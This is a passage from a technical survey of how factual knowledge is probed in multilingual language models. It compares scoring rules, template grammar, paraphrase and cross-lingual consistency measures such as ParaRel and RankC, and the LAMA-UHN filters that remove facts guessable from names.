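Which training method looks better depends on the scoring rule. Training on the original sentences scores higher in all three languages if the answer has to be in the language of the prompt, and training on the mixed sentences scores higher if English is allowed. For example, after training on mixed sentences, mBERT completed the Greek prompt "Category theory is part of ___" with the English word "mathematics".

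Jiang and colleagues conclude that code-switching helps mBERT retrieve facts, though it gives the answers in English, but some of the gain has other causes. Training on the original sentences already raised the Greek score from 4.5 to 11.5 percent, probably because the sentences mention the subjects in the test and often state the facts. The mixed sentences also trained the model to put English names into Greek text, and these may be easier to produce because they have fewer tokens. Before the extra training, accepting English answers added only half a point to the Greek score, so mBERT was losing few points by answering in English.

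Some recent tests are much more lenient. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) tells its grader to accept aliases, transliterations, mixed languages and answers in a different language. This makes sense for testing whether a model has stored a fact, but it would overstate how useful the model is to someone who reads only Greek.

### Three English scores for one model

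The rules make it possible to explain part of the difference between mBERT's English scores.

| | Facts | Number of masks | Possible answers | P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | X-FACTR: 45,684 facts, 46 relations | Chosen by the highest sum | Any tokens | 13.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | mLAMA: 37,498 facts, 43 relations | Correct number given | Any tokens | 19.1 |
| Kassner and colleagues | mLAMA: the same facts | Set by each listed answer | Recorded objects | 35.0 |

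The model and the facts are the same, so the 16-point difference between 19.1 and 35.0 percent comes from scoring. The list raised the score by that much even though Kassner and colleagues did not tell the model how long the correct answer was. Without the list, mBERT would look worse than the fixed-answers baseline on T-REx (22.0 percent), but with the list it would look much better.

The difference between 13.6 and 19.1 has at least two causes. X-FACTR uses a different sample of facts, and its rule often picks the wrong number of masks. The number of masks could account for most of the difference, since X-FACTR scores stayed below 20 percent even with the correct number. X-FACTR's more generous treatment of aliases should have raised its score, so it can't explain the lower result. Separating the causes would require applying both rules to the same facts.

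### What a list of answers repairs and what it gives away

Typed querying makes the most difference for answers of several tokens. For these, Kassner and colleagues report an average P@1 across mLAMA's 53 languages of 3 percent when the model can choose freely and 17 percent when it chooses from the list. In both cases, they scored each answer by averaging its tokens' log probabilities. Averaging also did badly in X-FACTR's open search, so a different scoring rule might have raised the 3 percent somewhat.

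The list also reduces problems caused by the prompt's wording. Given "[X] was born in ___", English BERT tends to predict a city, but mBERT predicts a year. A year is a reasonable answer, so predicting one is little evidence that mBERT hasn't stored the birthplace. French uses different words for "in" before different countries ("à Chypre", "au Mexique", "en Inde"), while a template has only one, so a model may give the correct country a low score because it makes the sentence ungrammatical. The list rules out other kinds of words, but the grammar may still favour one country over another.

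However, the list of candidate answers also reveals the type and spelling of the answer, and it always includes the correct one. A person who wants to know a birthplace has no such list. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (2024) therefore lets models choose among all the names in its dataset, whatever their type. This still solves the problem of long answers, but the model must infer that the answer is a city rather than a person.

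Choosing from a list also lets a model score with only a weak preference for the right answer. Antarctica is the answer to 72 percent of LAMA's facts about continents, many of which are about small islands. Without a list, a model has to rank "Antarctica" above every other token in its vocabulary. With typed querying, it only has to rank "Antarctica" above a few other continents, even if all of them have tiny probabilities. A correct answer could then reflect a fact the model has stored but would rarely produce, or just a vague association between islands and Antarctica.

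Wiland and colleagues tried to make such guesses less useful. Their test, BEAR, also uses lists of candidate answers, but each answer in a relation is correct equally often, and they removed subjects whose names contain the answer. A random choice would be right 4.7 percent of the time. With English prompts, the smaller XLM-R scored 11.4 percent and the larger one 14.3 percent, while the larger English BERT scored 19.9 percent. All three scored well below the 38.5 percent that English BERT gets with typed querying on LAMA. The two tests also differ in their facts and scoring rules, but LAMA was still easier when Wiland and colleagues applied their own rule to the relations that both tests share.

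Lists can also differ between languages. If a language has names for only some of a relation's objects, its list may be shorter and the correct answer easier to find. *BMLAMA*, a dataset introduced in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023), avoids this by keeping only prompts whose possible answers all exist in every language. It has about 6,700 prompts in 17 languages, and a 53-language version has 3,000.

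Even identical lists can produce a false difference between languages. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one decoder model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, using tokenizers that split both languages into pieces of similar length. They tested each model on school science questions in its own language. The table shows accuracy in percent.

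| Scoring rule | English | Spanish | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed answers, sum | 71.6 | 66.3 | 5.3 |
| Listed answers, average per token | 65.7 | 57.7 | 8.0 |
| Free answers | 33.1 | 33.2 | −0.1 |

The models do equally well when they write their own answers, which suggests that the English lead comes from the wording of the listed answers. Translation errors in the Spanish text could still have removed some knowledge, and free answers are a strict test for such small models. But the English lead also shrank to less than a point when Janeiro and colleagues gave every option up to six wordings and used the most likely one. Names can be worded in fewer ways than answers to science questions, so the effect on mLAMA may be smaller. It could still matter for a country or company whose usual name in one language differs from the one Wikidata records.

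## Rewriting the prompt: grammar, paraphrase and language

A model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt even when the fact and the scoring rule stay the same. Some researchers correct the grammar of prompts because bad grammar may hide facts the model has stored. Others paraphrase or translate a prompt to see whether the answer stays the same, and many treat a stable answer as a sign of knowledge.

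### Errors in fixed templates

Fixed templates cause grammatical errors in Czech, as they do in Russian. mLAMA's Czech birthplace template always uses the masculine verb "narodil" and leaves names in their dictionary form. For "Cunigunde of Luxembourg was born in Luxembourg", it produces "Kunhuta Lucemburská se narodil v Lucembursko". The correct sentence is "Kunhuta Lucemburská se narodila v Lucembursku", with a feminine verb and the ending that the country's name takes after "v" ("in").

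A template can also use the wrong word. mLAMA's Czech templates about capital cities translate "capital" as "kapitál", which means money for investment, as Semenov and Sennrich point out in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*.

Kassner and colleagues, who made mLAMA, found that errors in the templates mattered little for mBERT. Native speakers corrected the templates in three languages and reworded some to make the model more likely to answer with the right type of word. The table gives mBERT's P@1 in percent when its answers are not restricted to a list of candidates, with the number of changed templates in brackets.

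| Language | Machine translation | Corrected | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 18.1 | 19.4 (6) | 20.9 (18) |
| Hindi | 5.4 | 6.2 (14) | 6.2 (1) |
| Japanese | 0.4 | 0.4 (14) | 0.7 (5) |

With typed querying, machine-translated templates also did about as well as native speakers' templates.

This is decent evidence that mistranslated templates were not the main cause of mBERT's low scores. It is weaker evidence about grammar, because a corrected template still uses one sentence for all subjects, and no single Czech sentence has the right verb for both Kunhuta and a man called Karel. None of the three languages is Slavic, and the Japanese score was probably so low because the answers were long, which no template can fix.

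Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, had 14 native speakers review machine-translated templates in 11 languages. The reviewers rejected 16 percent and amended another 20 percent. The corrected templates raised the accuracy of mBERT and XLM-R by only one or two percentage points, and only in a couple of languages. Removing the full stop at the end of the prompt sometimes had a larger effect, raising mBERT's accuracy in Chinese from 22 to 27 percent and lowering English BERT's from 39 to 32 percent.

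### Translating whole sentences

Semenov and Sennrich avoided fixed templates in the target languages by putting the names into the English template and then translating the whole sentence, so that the translation program could match the endings to the names. They tested Llama-2-7B, a decoder model, on mLAMA facts from 15 relations in four Slavic languages and from eight relations in five other languages. They gave the model the sentence up to the answer and compared the probability of the right answer with those of up to 50 distractors from the same relation. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the right answer was the most probable.

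| Language | mLAMA template | Google Translate | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2 | 58.6 | 54.5 |
| Czech | 57.9 | 67.0 | 61.5 |
| Ukrainian | 48.8 | 52.5 | 49.2 |
| Croatian | 70.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| Spanish | 72.5 | 72.5 | – |
| Danish | 56.8 | 64.0 | – |
| Vietnamese | 58.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Indonesian | 54.7 | 78.6 | – |
| Chinese | 2.0 | 5.9 | – |

The gains are large in some languages, but Spanish and Croatian show none. The gains do not follow the amount of training text, since Danish improves and Croatian does not, although both make up a tiny share of Llama-2's data.

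The two largest gains were in Vietnamese and Indonesian. Words in these languages hardly change their endings, so better grammar cannot explain the gains. Semenov and Sennrich attribute them mainly to better translations of the relations. In Chinese, most of the gain came from sentences that kept the Latin spelling of a name or added it in brackets.

Word choice also matters in Czech. With "kapitál" corrected, the score for naming a country's or region's capital rose from 52 to 89 percent, and the score for the reverse relation from 79 to 83 percent. Judging by the number of facts in each relation, these two relations account for about half of the Czech gain when it is averaged over facts, and about 30 percent when it is averaged over relations.

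To isolate one grammatical error, Semenov and Sennrich looked at the birthplaces and places of death of women, for whom the templates always had the wrong verb ending. Google Translate used the right ending in 90 percent of these sentences in both Czech and Ukrainian, but the score rose from 37.5 to 59.1 percent in Czech and fell from 31.1 to 24.6 percent in Ukrainian. ChatGPT got the ending right even more often in both languages, and its translations raised both scores, though by less than Google's in Czech. The published percentages imply only 88 facts in Czech and 61 in Ukrainian, so the Ukrainian drop amounts to four facts.

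Google Translate also added clarifications, for example that "The Pianist" is a film. These gave the model information about the subject that the template left out, and probably explain part of Google's lead over ChatGPT, which had to use the names in Wikidata. Some of the gain could also come from the scoring. Semenov and Sennrich accepted the right answer with or without its grammatical ending, and the version with the ending ranked six to nine places higher on average. Their description doesn't make clear whether the distractors had matching endings. If they didn't, a more grammatical prompt would favour the right answer simply because it fits the sentence grammatically.

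These results do not contradict the earlier ones for mBERT. Kassner and colleagues corrected one template per relation, while Semenov and Sennrich replaced every sentence and often changed the subject's name too. The models also differ, because a decoder model sees only the words before the answer. Errors there may do more harm than in a masked model, although in these sentences little more than a full stop follows the answer. Neither study tested mBERT or XLM-R on sentences translated as a whole, so the gain is unproven for masked models. Grammatical answers might even lower mBERT's scores if its tokenizer splits the inflected form "Lucembursku" into more pieces than the base form "Lucembursko".

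### Consistency across paraphrases

A model can also give different answers to several grammatical prompts about the same fact. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, measured how often this happens in English masked language models. Their test, ParaRel, has 328 templates for 38 relations, or about nine per relation. They define consistency as the share of template pairs that produce the same answer:

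consistency = pairs with the same answer / all pairs

A set of n templates has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three templates make three pairs and nine make 36. The researchers used typed querying and only one-token answers. They left out many-to-many relations, in which two different answers can both be true.

These are some answers from the larger BERT:

| Subject and relation | Recorded object | Answers to three templates | Consistency |
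|---|---|---|---|
| Wales, capital | Cardiff | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | 3/3 |
| Yahoo! Messenger, developer | Yahoo | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 3/3 |
| Nissan Livina Geniss, manufacturer | Nissan | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 1/3 |
| Adriaan Pauw, place of birth | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | 0/3 |

Consistency does not measure whether an answer is right, so Yahoo! Messenger gets the same score as Wales. The answers about Pauw would count as knowledge under Petroni and colleagues' definition, because LAMA's template, "[X] was born in [Y]", produced "Amsterdam". The other two templates, "[X] is native to [Y]" and "[X] is a [Y]-born person", may suggest a country more than a city, which would make them imperfect paraphrases, though "Madagascar" is still a strange answer for a Dutch statesman.

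The next table gives the averages in percent. A fact counts in the last column only if the model answers correctly with every template.

| Model | Accuracy with LAMA's template | Consistency | Correct with every template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| BERT, smaller | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
| BERT, larger | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 39.0 | 52.1 | 16.4 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |

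A baseline that always gives a relation's most common object is perfectly consistent and requires no knowledge of any subject. On the strict measure in the last column, it scores higher than both versions of RoBERTa and only six points lower than the larger BERT.

Elazar and colleagues found that BERT was more consistent about facts it seemed to have stored. The larger BERT's consistency was 65.2 percent for facts it got right with at least one template and 48.1 percent for facts it never got right. Relations with high accuracy also tended to have high consistency. The larger BERT reached 92 percent on one of the relations about capitals but only 44 percent on who owns what. We would expect this pattern if BERT recalls stored facts, but also if some relations are easier to guess than others. Consistency of 48.1 percent is high for facts the model always got wrong, so BERT must often repeat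 an answer for reasons other than having stored the right one.

Training a model on more text does not always make it more consistent. Elazar and colleagues found that a version of RoBERTa trained on a million tokens had a consistency of 37.1 percent and an accuracy of 11.2 percent. In a version trained on 100 million tokens, accuracy nearly doubled to 22.1 percent, but consistency was lower, at 31.5 percent. The million-token version also had fewer parameters, so the amount of text may not be the only cause.

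### Paraphrases in other languages

Fierro and Søgaard translated ParaRel with five translation systems to make mParaRel, which covers 46 languages including English. They kept a translated template if two systems agreed on it or if it came from Microsoft's translator, which native speakers had found reliable in several languages. They also added mLAMA's templates. They tested mBERT and the larger XLM-R with typed querying, and allowed answers of several tokens.

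Consistency averaged 43 percent for both models and was highest in English and Vietnamese. XLM-R's scores varied less between languages than mBERT's, and it was much more consistent in Greek, but it was less accurate overall. The table gives mBERT's results in three languages, as percentages. The third column is the share of template pairs for which both answers were correct. The last column divides that share by consistency to give a rough estimate of how often mBERT was right when its answers agreed.

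| Language | Accuracy | Consistency | Both answers correct | Correct when answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35 | 53 | 28 | 53 |
| Chinese | 27 | 51 | 20 | 39 |
| Japanese | 15 | 52 | 10 | 19 |

mBERT is almost as consistent in Japanese as in English, but when its Japanese answers agree, they are usually wrong. Fierro and Søgaard explain that it often predicts the same frequent token whatever the wording. By the share of pairs with two correct answers, Japanese is among the worst languages for both mBERT and XLM-R. The consistency score alone would have suggested that mBERT's knowledge is about equally stable in all three languages.

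Translation can raise or lower measured consistency. A bad translation may change a prompt's meaning, so that a different answer is reasonable. Several English paraphrases can also become nearly the same sentence in another language, which makes it easier to answer them alike. The native speakers' corrections changed consistency by only a point or two in a few languages, so outright mistakes are probably not the main reason for the low scores. But the reviewers saw only half the templates in each of their 11 languages.

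A paraphrase still names the subject and asks for the fact directly. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) puts the question into a short story instead. In one prompt, a person with an invented name is travelling to a country on business, and the model has to supply the official language for the paperwork. The researchers tested nine decoder models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 1,742 facts in five languages. The models generally recalled fewer facts from the stories than from direct questions, especially about capitals, native languages and headquarters. The larger Llama and Gemma models lost less accuracy than the smaller ones.

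Accuracy on continents hardly changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that this relation is less sensitive to context because it has few possible answers. Having few possible answers also makes guessing easier, so a stable score on continents is weaker evidence of stored facts than a stable score on headquarters would be.

### Comparing answers in two languages

If a model has stored a fact in a form that does not depend on language, it should also give the same answer when the prompt is translated from English to Spanish. Jirui Qi, Raquel Fernández and Arianna Bisazza introduced RankC, a measure of this consistency, in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. RankC compares how the model ranks all the candidate answers, right or wrong, whereas Jiang and colleagues had earlier compared only the correct answers.

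For a prompt with N candidates, let o_j be the share of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common. Then

RankC = Σ_j w_j × o_j, where w_j = exp(N − j) / Σ_k exp(N − k)

The weights w_j add up to 1, and each is about 2.7 times as large as the next, so the top of the ranking counts most. The researchers give an example with three candidates for the original language of *The Godfather*:

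| j | Top j in English | Top j in Spanish | Overlap (o_j) | Weight (w_j) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | Italian | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Italian, English | Italian, Russian | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Italian, English, Russian | Italian, Russian, English | 1 | 0.09 |

RankC for this prompt is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.88. The model is highly consistent across the two languages, but it is wrong in both because the film is in English. The score for a pair of languages is the average over all prompts.

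The prompts in BMLAMA, the researchers' dataset, have about ten candidates each. If the top answer is the same in both languages for every prompt, RankC is at least 63 percent. The researchers call two languages highly consistent from about that level. Two random orderings of ten candidates would score about 16 percent on average, so a RankC of 25 percent is not far above chance. A model can also score above chance without sharing any facts between the languages, for example if it ranks the same famous companies highly in both.

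The table gives average results for 17 languages, in percent. mT5 reads the whole prompt before it generates an answer.

| Model | Type | RankC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, larger | Masked | 32.0 | 32.5 |
| mT5-large | Reads prompt, then generates | 32.3 | 33.4 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Decoder | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| BLOOM, 0.56 billion | Decoder | 23.1 | 21.1 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | Decoder | 26.3 | 27.8 |

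In Qi, Fernández and Bisazza's tests, BLOOM became more consistent across languages with each increase in size, but by only three points in total, while its accuracy rose by nearly seven. Their conclusion that larger models are more accurate but not more consistent is therefore slightly too strong. They varied size only in decoder models, but the larger versions of XLM-R that Ai and colleagues tested were also little more consistent than the smaller ones.

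The researchers designed RankC to be independent of accuracy, and shared errors do raise its score. Even so, RankC and accuracy are close for every model in the table. This is not surprising, since a model that gives more right answers in both languages must also give matching answers more often.

### Disagreement and bad prompts

Low consistency between languages does not by itself show that a model stores facts separately in each language. mBERT gives the same answer to both prompts in only about half of English paraphrase pairs, and a translation usually changes a prompt more than a paraphrase does. Consistency between languages therefore needs to be compared with consistency within one language.

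Agreement between languages can be low even when a model stores each fact only once for all of them. Suppose a prompt in any language retrieves a random half of such a model's facts. For any two languages, the model would then answer correctly in both for 25 percent of the facts and in at least one for 75 percent, so the overlap in correct answers would be one third. The 34 percent overlap that Jiang and colleagues found between English and Dutch therefore does not rule out that mBERT stores each fact only once.

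*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports that four decoder models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3, give unstable answers across languages. The study collected 20 free-form answers per fact in each language, converted them to English, and compared how often each answer appeared. Using many answers keeps a single unrepresentative one from deciding the result. The template also varied at random, so some of the instability could come from the wording rather than the language. Comparing two batches of answers in the same language would show how much.

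### Shared tokens and shared facts

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza also asked why some pairs of languages are more consistent than others. They measured how many tokens two languages share when each model's tokenizer splits the same translated text. For XLM-R, this overlap correlated with consistency (RankC) at 0.79 across pairs of the 17 languages. Consistency correlated at only 0.42 with how closely related the languages are, and had no clear correlation with how similar their grammar is. On a 53-language version of the test, token overlap still correlated with XLM-R's consistency at 0.63.

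They suggest that facts pass between languages mostly through shared tokens. For example, Russian and Ukrainian were BLOOM's most consistent pair, but when asked where David Cameron worked, in two prompts with few tokens in common, BLOOM answered "London" in Russian and "Moscow" in Ukrainian.

Shared tokens can also make answers agree without any transfer of facts. If two languages spell a name the same way, the model processes the same tokens in both and may make the same guess. Languages with many tokens in common tend to have similar scripts, and their speakers often have similar histories and news, so the correlation between shared tokens and matching answers does not isolate the effect of the tokens.

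An experiment with BLOOM's 3-billion-parameter version is better evidence that consistent languages use some of the same parameters. The researchers edited the model's parameters so that, in English, it would associate Steve Jobs with Microsoft instead of Apple. They then compared its scores for the two companies in other languages. Apple's share of the combined score changed as follows:

| Language | RankC with English | Apple's share before | Apple's share after |
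|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Spanish | 52% | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Vietnamese | 49% | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Hungarian | 26% | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Greek | 24% | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The names had the same tokens in every language, so different spellings cannot explain why the edit affected Spanish but hardly affected Greek. Five other prompts showed the same pattern. However, Spanish and Vietnamese are among BLOOM's official training languages, while Hungarian and Greek are not. The experiment may mainly separate languages the model learned well from languages it barely saw, and six prompts are too few to be sure.

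The researchers also speculated that a larger vocabulary could make a model less consistent, because two languages would then share fewer word pieces. Ai and colleagues tested this by comparing the smaller XLM-R with XLM-V, a similar masked model whose vocabulary is more than three times as large. XLM-V was slightly more consistent. Consistency improved much more in versions of masked models trained on sentences that mix languages, or trained to match words with their translations, especially for languages that do not use the Latin script. Sharing word pieces may help a model connect two languages, but it does not seem necessary.

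### Training models to agree

Training can make a model more consistent across paraphrases. Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller BERT with an added penalty when two paraphrases gave different probabilities for the candidate answers. They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2 to 64.0 percent, and accuracy from 45.6 to 47.4 percent. When they left out the usual training on masked words and kept only the penalty, consistency rose to 80.8 percent, but accuracy fell to 16.9 percent, below the 24.4 percent of the fixed-answer baseline.

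*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of making decoder models' answers more consistent across languages. The most reliable method trains the model to rank the candidate answers in the same order in every language, without marking which one is correct. The table shows its BMLAMA results in percent. RankC here is averaged over language pairs that include English, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier averages.

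| Model | RankC before | RankC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 39.0 | 54.6 | 36.9 | 51.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 35.2 | 55.6 | 31.4 | 51.0 |
| Aya Expanse, 8 billion | 41.9 | 54.8 | 39.5 | 52.2 |

Accuracy rose nearly as much as consistency, probably because right answers in one language helped to correct wrong ones in others. This is some evidence that the models had facts available that they produced in only some languages. But the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, and improvements carried over poorly to tasks with a different answer format. Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) also found in *PolyFact* that this method produced the largest gains in consistency on their 60,000 facts in 12 languages, but the gains did not carry over to answers the models wrote freely. The training may therefore mostly change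 how a model ranks a list of answers.

In decoder models, too, consistency can rise while accuracy falls. When Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 to prefer its English answers on multiple-choice exam questions, RankC rose by about five points and accuracy fell by about four. Stability across languages can also be misleading. *SWORD* (2026), which tests whether models reject false versions of facts, reports that Qwen3, another decoder model, appeared stable on the false statements only because it tended to answer "False" to everything.

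*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a measure that gives no credit for shared errors. It takes the claims that a large language model judges correctly in English and counts how many it also judges correctly in the other language:

directional consistency = P(correct in other language | correct in English)

The measure no longer counts wrong answers that match across languages, but it still counts matching guesses that happen to be right. A model that answers "True" to every claim would score 100 percent, because it would be right about the same true claims in both languages.

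Some questions should have different answers in different languages. Qi and colleagues give the example of whether to tip after a restaurant meal, where the expected answer is usually yes in English and no in Japanese. They tested whether training models to answer consistently across languages erased such differences. The training caused no systematic loss of accuracy when the models chose from a list, but accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the models wrote their own answers, mainly in languages other than English.

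## Answers that can be guessed from names and shared words

Rewording a prompt usually leaves the subject's name unchanged, so an answer that a model takes from the name can stay the same under every wording. A name can contain all or part of the answer (string overlap), as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat." It can also suggest the answer without containing it (a naming cue). BERT relied on such a cue when it predicted that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, spoke Italian.

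A person's name often points to the right answer, since people with Italian names frequently speak Italian. But *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) notes that "Lee" is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries, and that migration and international marriages weaken the link between names and nationality. A model that relied on names alone could therefore score well but still be wrong about many people.

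### How LAMA-UHN removes guessable facts

Poerner and colleagues built LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names") by applying two filters to the T-REx and Google-RE parts of LAMA.

The string match filter deletes a fact if the subject's name contains the answer, regardless of capitalization. For example, it deletes the fact that Apple makes the Apple Watch. It deletes 12 percent of all facts, but 81 percent of those about manufacturers and 75 percent of those about what something is named after.

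The person name filter applies to seven relations: nationality, native language, language used, and place of birth and place of death in both T-REx and Google-RE. For the native language of Jean Marais, it works as follows:

1. Split the name at the space into "Jean" and "Marais".
2. Give BERT the prompt "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", and then the same prompt with "Marais". For other relations, the prompt has "city" or "country" instead of "language".
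3. Delete the fact if the recorded answer, "French", is among BERT's top three predictions for either name.

The filter deletes a fact if BERT ranks the answer among its top three guesses for any part of the person's name. For example, it deletes the fact that Tommy Nilsson's native language is Swedish because BERT ranks "Swedish" first for "Nilsson", even though "Swedish" is not in the top three for "Tommy". In T-REx, the filter removes more than half of the facts about nationality, native language and language used. About 32,000 of the original 39,567 facts remain after both filters.

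### How much BERT's scores fall

The smaller BERT scores 29.2 percent on the original facts, 22.3 percent after the string match filter and 20.2 percent after both filters. The larger BERT falls from 30.6 to 24.6 and then 23.0 percent.

These figures are averages over relations, and the effect is uneven across them. Three of the 44 relations account for nearly half of the drop in the smaller BERT's score after the string match filter. The person name filter lowers that model's score by an average of 13 points in the seven relations the filter covers, but by only two points overall.

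The next table gives the smaller BERT's P@1 in percent for some of the most affected relations. The last column is calculated from the published scores and numbers of facts.

| Relation | Facts before | Facts after | Score before | Score after | Score on deleted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 982 | 191 | 85.6 | 31.4 | 99 |
| Named after | 645 | 160 | 61.6 | 5.0 | 80 |
| Subclass of | 963 | 474 | 30.7 | 3.8 | 57 |
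| Native language | 977 | 415 | 72.2 | 45.8 | 92 |
| Language used | 969 | 361 | 65.0 | 37.7 | 81 |
| Place of birth (T-REx) | 944 | 728 | 21.1 | 9.8 | 59 |
| Nationality | 966 | 423 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

BERT gets nearly all of the deleted facts about manufacturers right, but less than a third of the others. Its high score on facts about what things are named after comes almost entirely from examples such as "Christmas Island is named after Christmas".

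Nationality is an exception, which shows that a helpful name doesn't always lead to a correct answer. The filters delete more than 500 nationality facts, mostly because BERT associates the person's name with the right country, yet BERT had answered none of them correctly. The recorded answers are countries, as in "Harumi Inoue is a Japan citizen", and BERT presumably predicts words such as "Japanese" instead.

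In *BERT-kNN*, Kassner and Schütze (2020) found a similar fall, from 27.7 to 20.6 percent, with a version of the smaller BERT that ignores capital letters. They also tested a system that combines BERT's predictions with words found in similar contexts in relevant Wikipedia articles. Its score fell less, from 39.4 to 34.8 percent, as one would expect if looking up the subject makes the name less important. They conclude that many of BERT's correct answers on LAMA are guesses.

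### Replacing the name with a vector

BERT might instead score lower on LAMA-UHN simply because the deleted facts are easier. They may, for instance, concern better-known people and products. A variant that Poerner and colleagues call E-BERT-replace makes it possible to test BERT without the names.

They started with Wikipedia2Vec, a program that learns a vector for each word and each Wikipedia article from the encyclopedia's text and links. BERT can't use these vectors directly because its own word vectors follow a different arrangement. The researchers therefore looked for a matrix W that converts one kind of vector into the other, by making this sum as small as possible:

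Σ_x ‖W a_x − b_x‖²

The variable x runs over the words that both vocabularies contain, a_x is the Wikipedia2Vec vector for the word, and b_x is BERT's vector for it. Multiplying the vector for the article on Jean Marais by W gives a vector that can replace the tokens "Jean", "Mara" and "##is" in BERT's input. BERT's parameters stay the same. Another variant, E-BERT-concat, gives BERT both the vector and the name.

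| Facts | BERT, smaller | E-BERT-replace | E-BERT-concat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LAMA | 29.2 | 29.1 | 36.2 |
| After string match filter | 22.3 | 29.2 | 32.6 |
| LAMA-UHN | 20.2 | 28.2 | 31.1 |

When facts are deleted for string overlap, BERT loses nine points and E-BERT-replace loses only one. This is strong evidence that the deleted facts were easy because of the names.

The evidence is less clear for the person name filter. On the seven relations it applies to, E-BERT-replace loses about 6 points on average and BERT loses 13. Some of the deleted facts therefore seem easier even without the person's name, perhaps because they more often have a common answer such as "French" or "Paris".

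The vectors also bring in information of their own. They come from Wikipedia, where the article on a French actor probably links to French films and theatres. E-BERT-replace therefore shows how well BERT can answer when it receives information about the subject, but not how much BERT itself had stored. (About 6 percent of the questions had no matching vector, so the researchers used the ordinary name for these.)

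The predictions for five French-speaking actors show how much BERT's answers vary with the name:

| Actor | BERT | E-BERT-replace | E-BERT-concat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Marais | French | French | French |
| Daniel Ceccaldi | Italian | French | French |
| Orane Demazis | Albanian | French | French |
| Sylvia Lopez | Spanish | French | Spanish |
| Annick Alane | English | French | French |

E-BERT-replace gets all five right, but so would a model that always predicted "French", the most common answer in this relation. BERT's errors are more informative, because a bias toward the most common answer can't easily explain "Albanian" and "Italian".

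### What the filters miss and what they remove unnecessarily

LAMA-UHN still contains many names that hint at the answer. The person name filter doesn't cover places, films or books, so the name "Gavrilovo-Posadsky District" can still suggest that the district is in Russia, and a French title is still a good clue to a work's original language. Neither filter accounts for answers that are common throughout a relation.

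Saynova and colleagues found further gaps when they used similar filters, plus one for cues in the wording, on the decoder model GPT-2 XL. In a test with computer-generated names of people, towns and companies, the filters found no cue for 1,771 of the model's consistent answers, even though these couldn't be recalled facts because the subjects were invented. The model associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. More than half of the 1,771 answers were about which country or region an invented town was the capital of.

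The person name filter also depends on the associations of one model, English BERT. If BERT doesn't associate a surname with Hungary but mBERT does, the fact stays in LAMA-UHN and mBERT can still guess the answer from the name. The filter may also lower BERT's score more than that of a model with different associations, because it deletes facts for which BERT's associations are right and keeps those for which they are wrong.

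Most importantly, a model may have recalled a fact that it could also have guessed. BERT was right about 92 percent of the deleted facts on native languages and about 46 percent of the remaining ones. Suppose it recalled 46 percent of the facts in both groups and guessed only in the deleted group. From the earlier formula, accuracy = k + (1 − k)g, its guesses would have been right 85 percent of the time:

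g = (0.92 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.85

In that case, BERT would have recalled half of the deleted facts that it got right. But the 46 percent could also be mostly guesses, such as "French" for people without typically French names, in which case BERT would have recalled far fewer. The scores fit both explanations. Filtering shows how BERT does on facts with less helpful names, but not how many of the deleted facts it had guessed.

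Another way to deal with helpful names is to keep the facts and change the wrong answers. Oji and colleagues did this when testing decoder models in Persian. When they drew the wrong answers at random, a Persian name was often enough to identify the only Iranian city among five options. They made a harder set in which the wrong answers for an Iranian's birthplace were other large Iranian cities. The models did much worse on this set, which suggests that cues had raised their scores on the random one. This method makes naming cues less useful while keeping people with typical names in the test. It works only when the model chooses from a list, and a string overlap would still give the answer away.

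### Multilingual models on LAMA-UHN

The typed-querying scores that Kassner and colleagues reported fall by about nine points on LAMA-UHN for mBERT with English prompts (from 35.0 to 25.7 percent), English BERT, and the vote across languages (from 41.1 to 32.1 percent). These drops are between a fifth and just over a quarter of the original scores.

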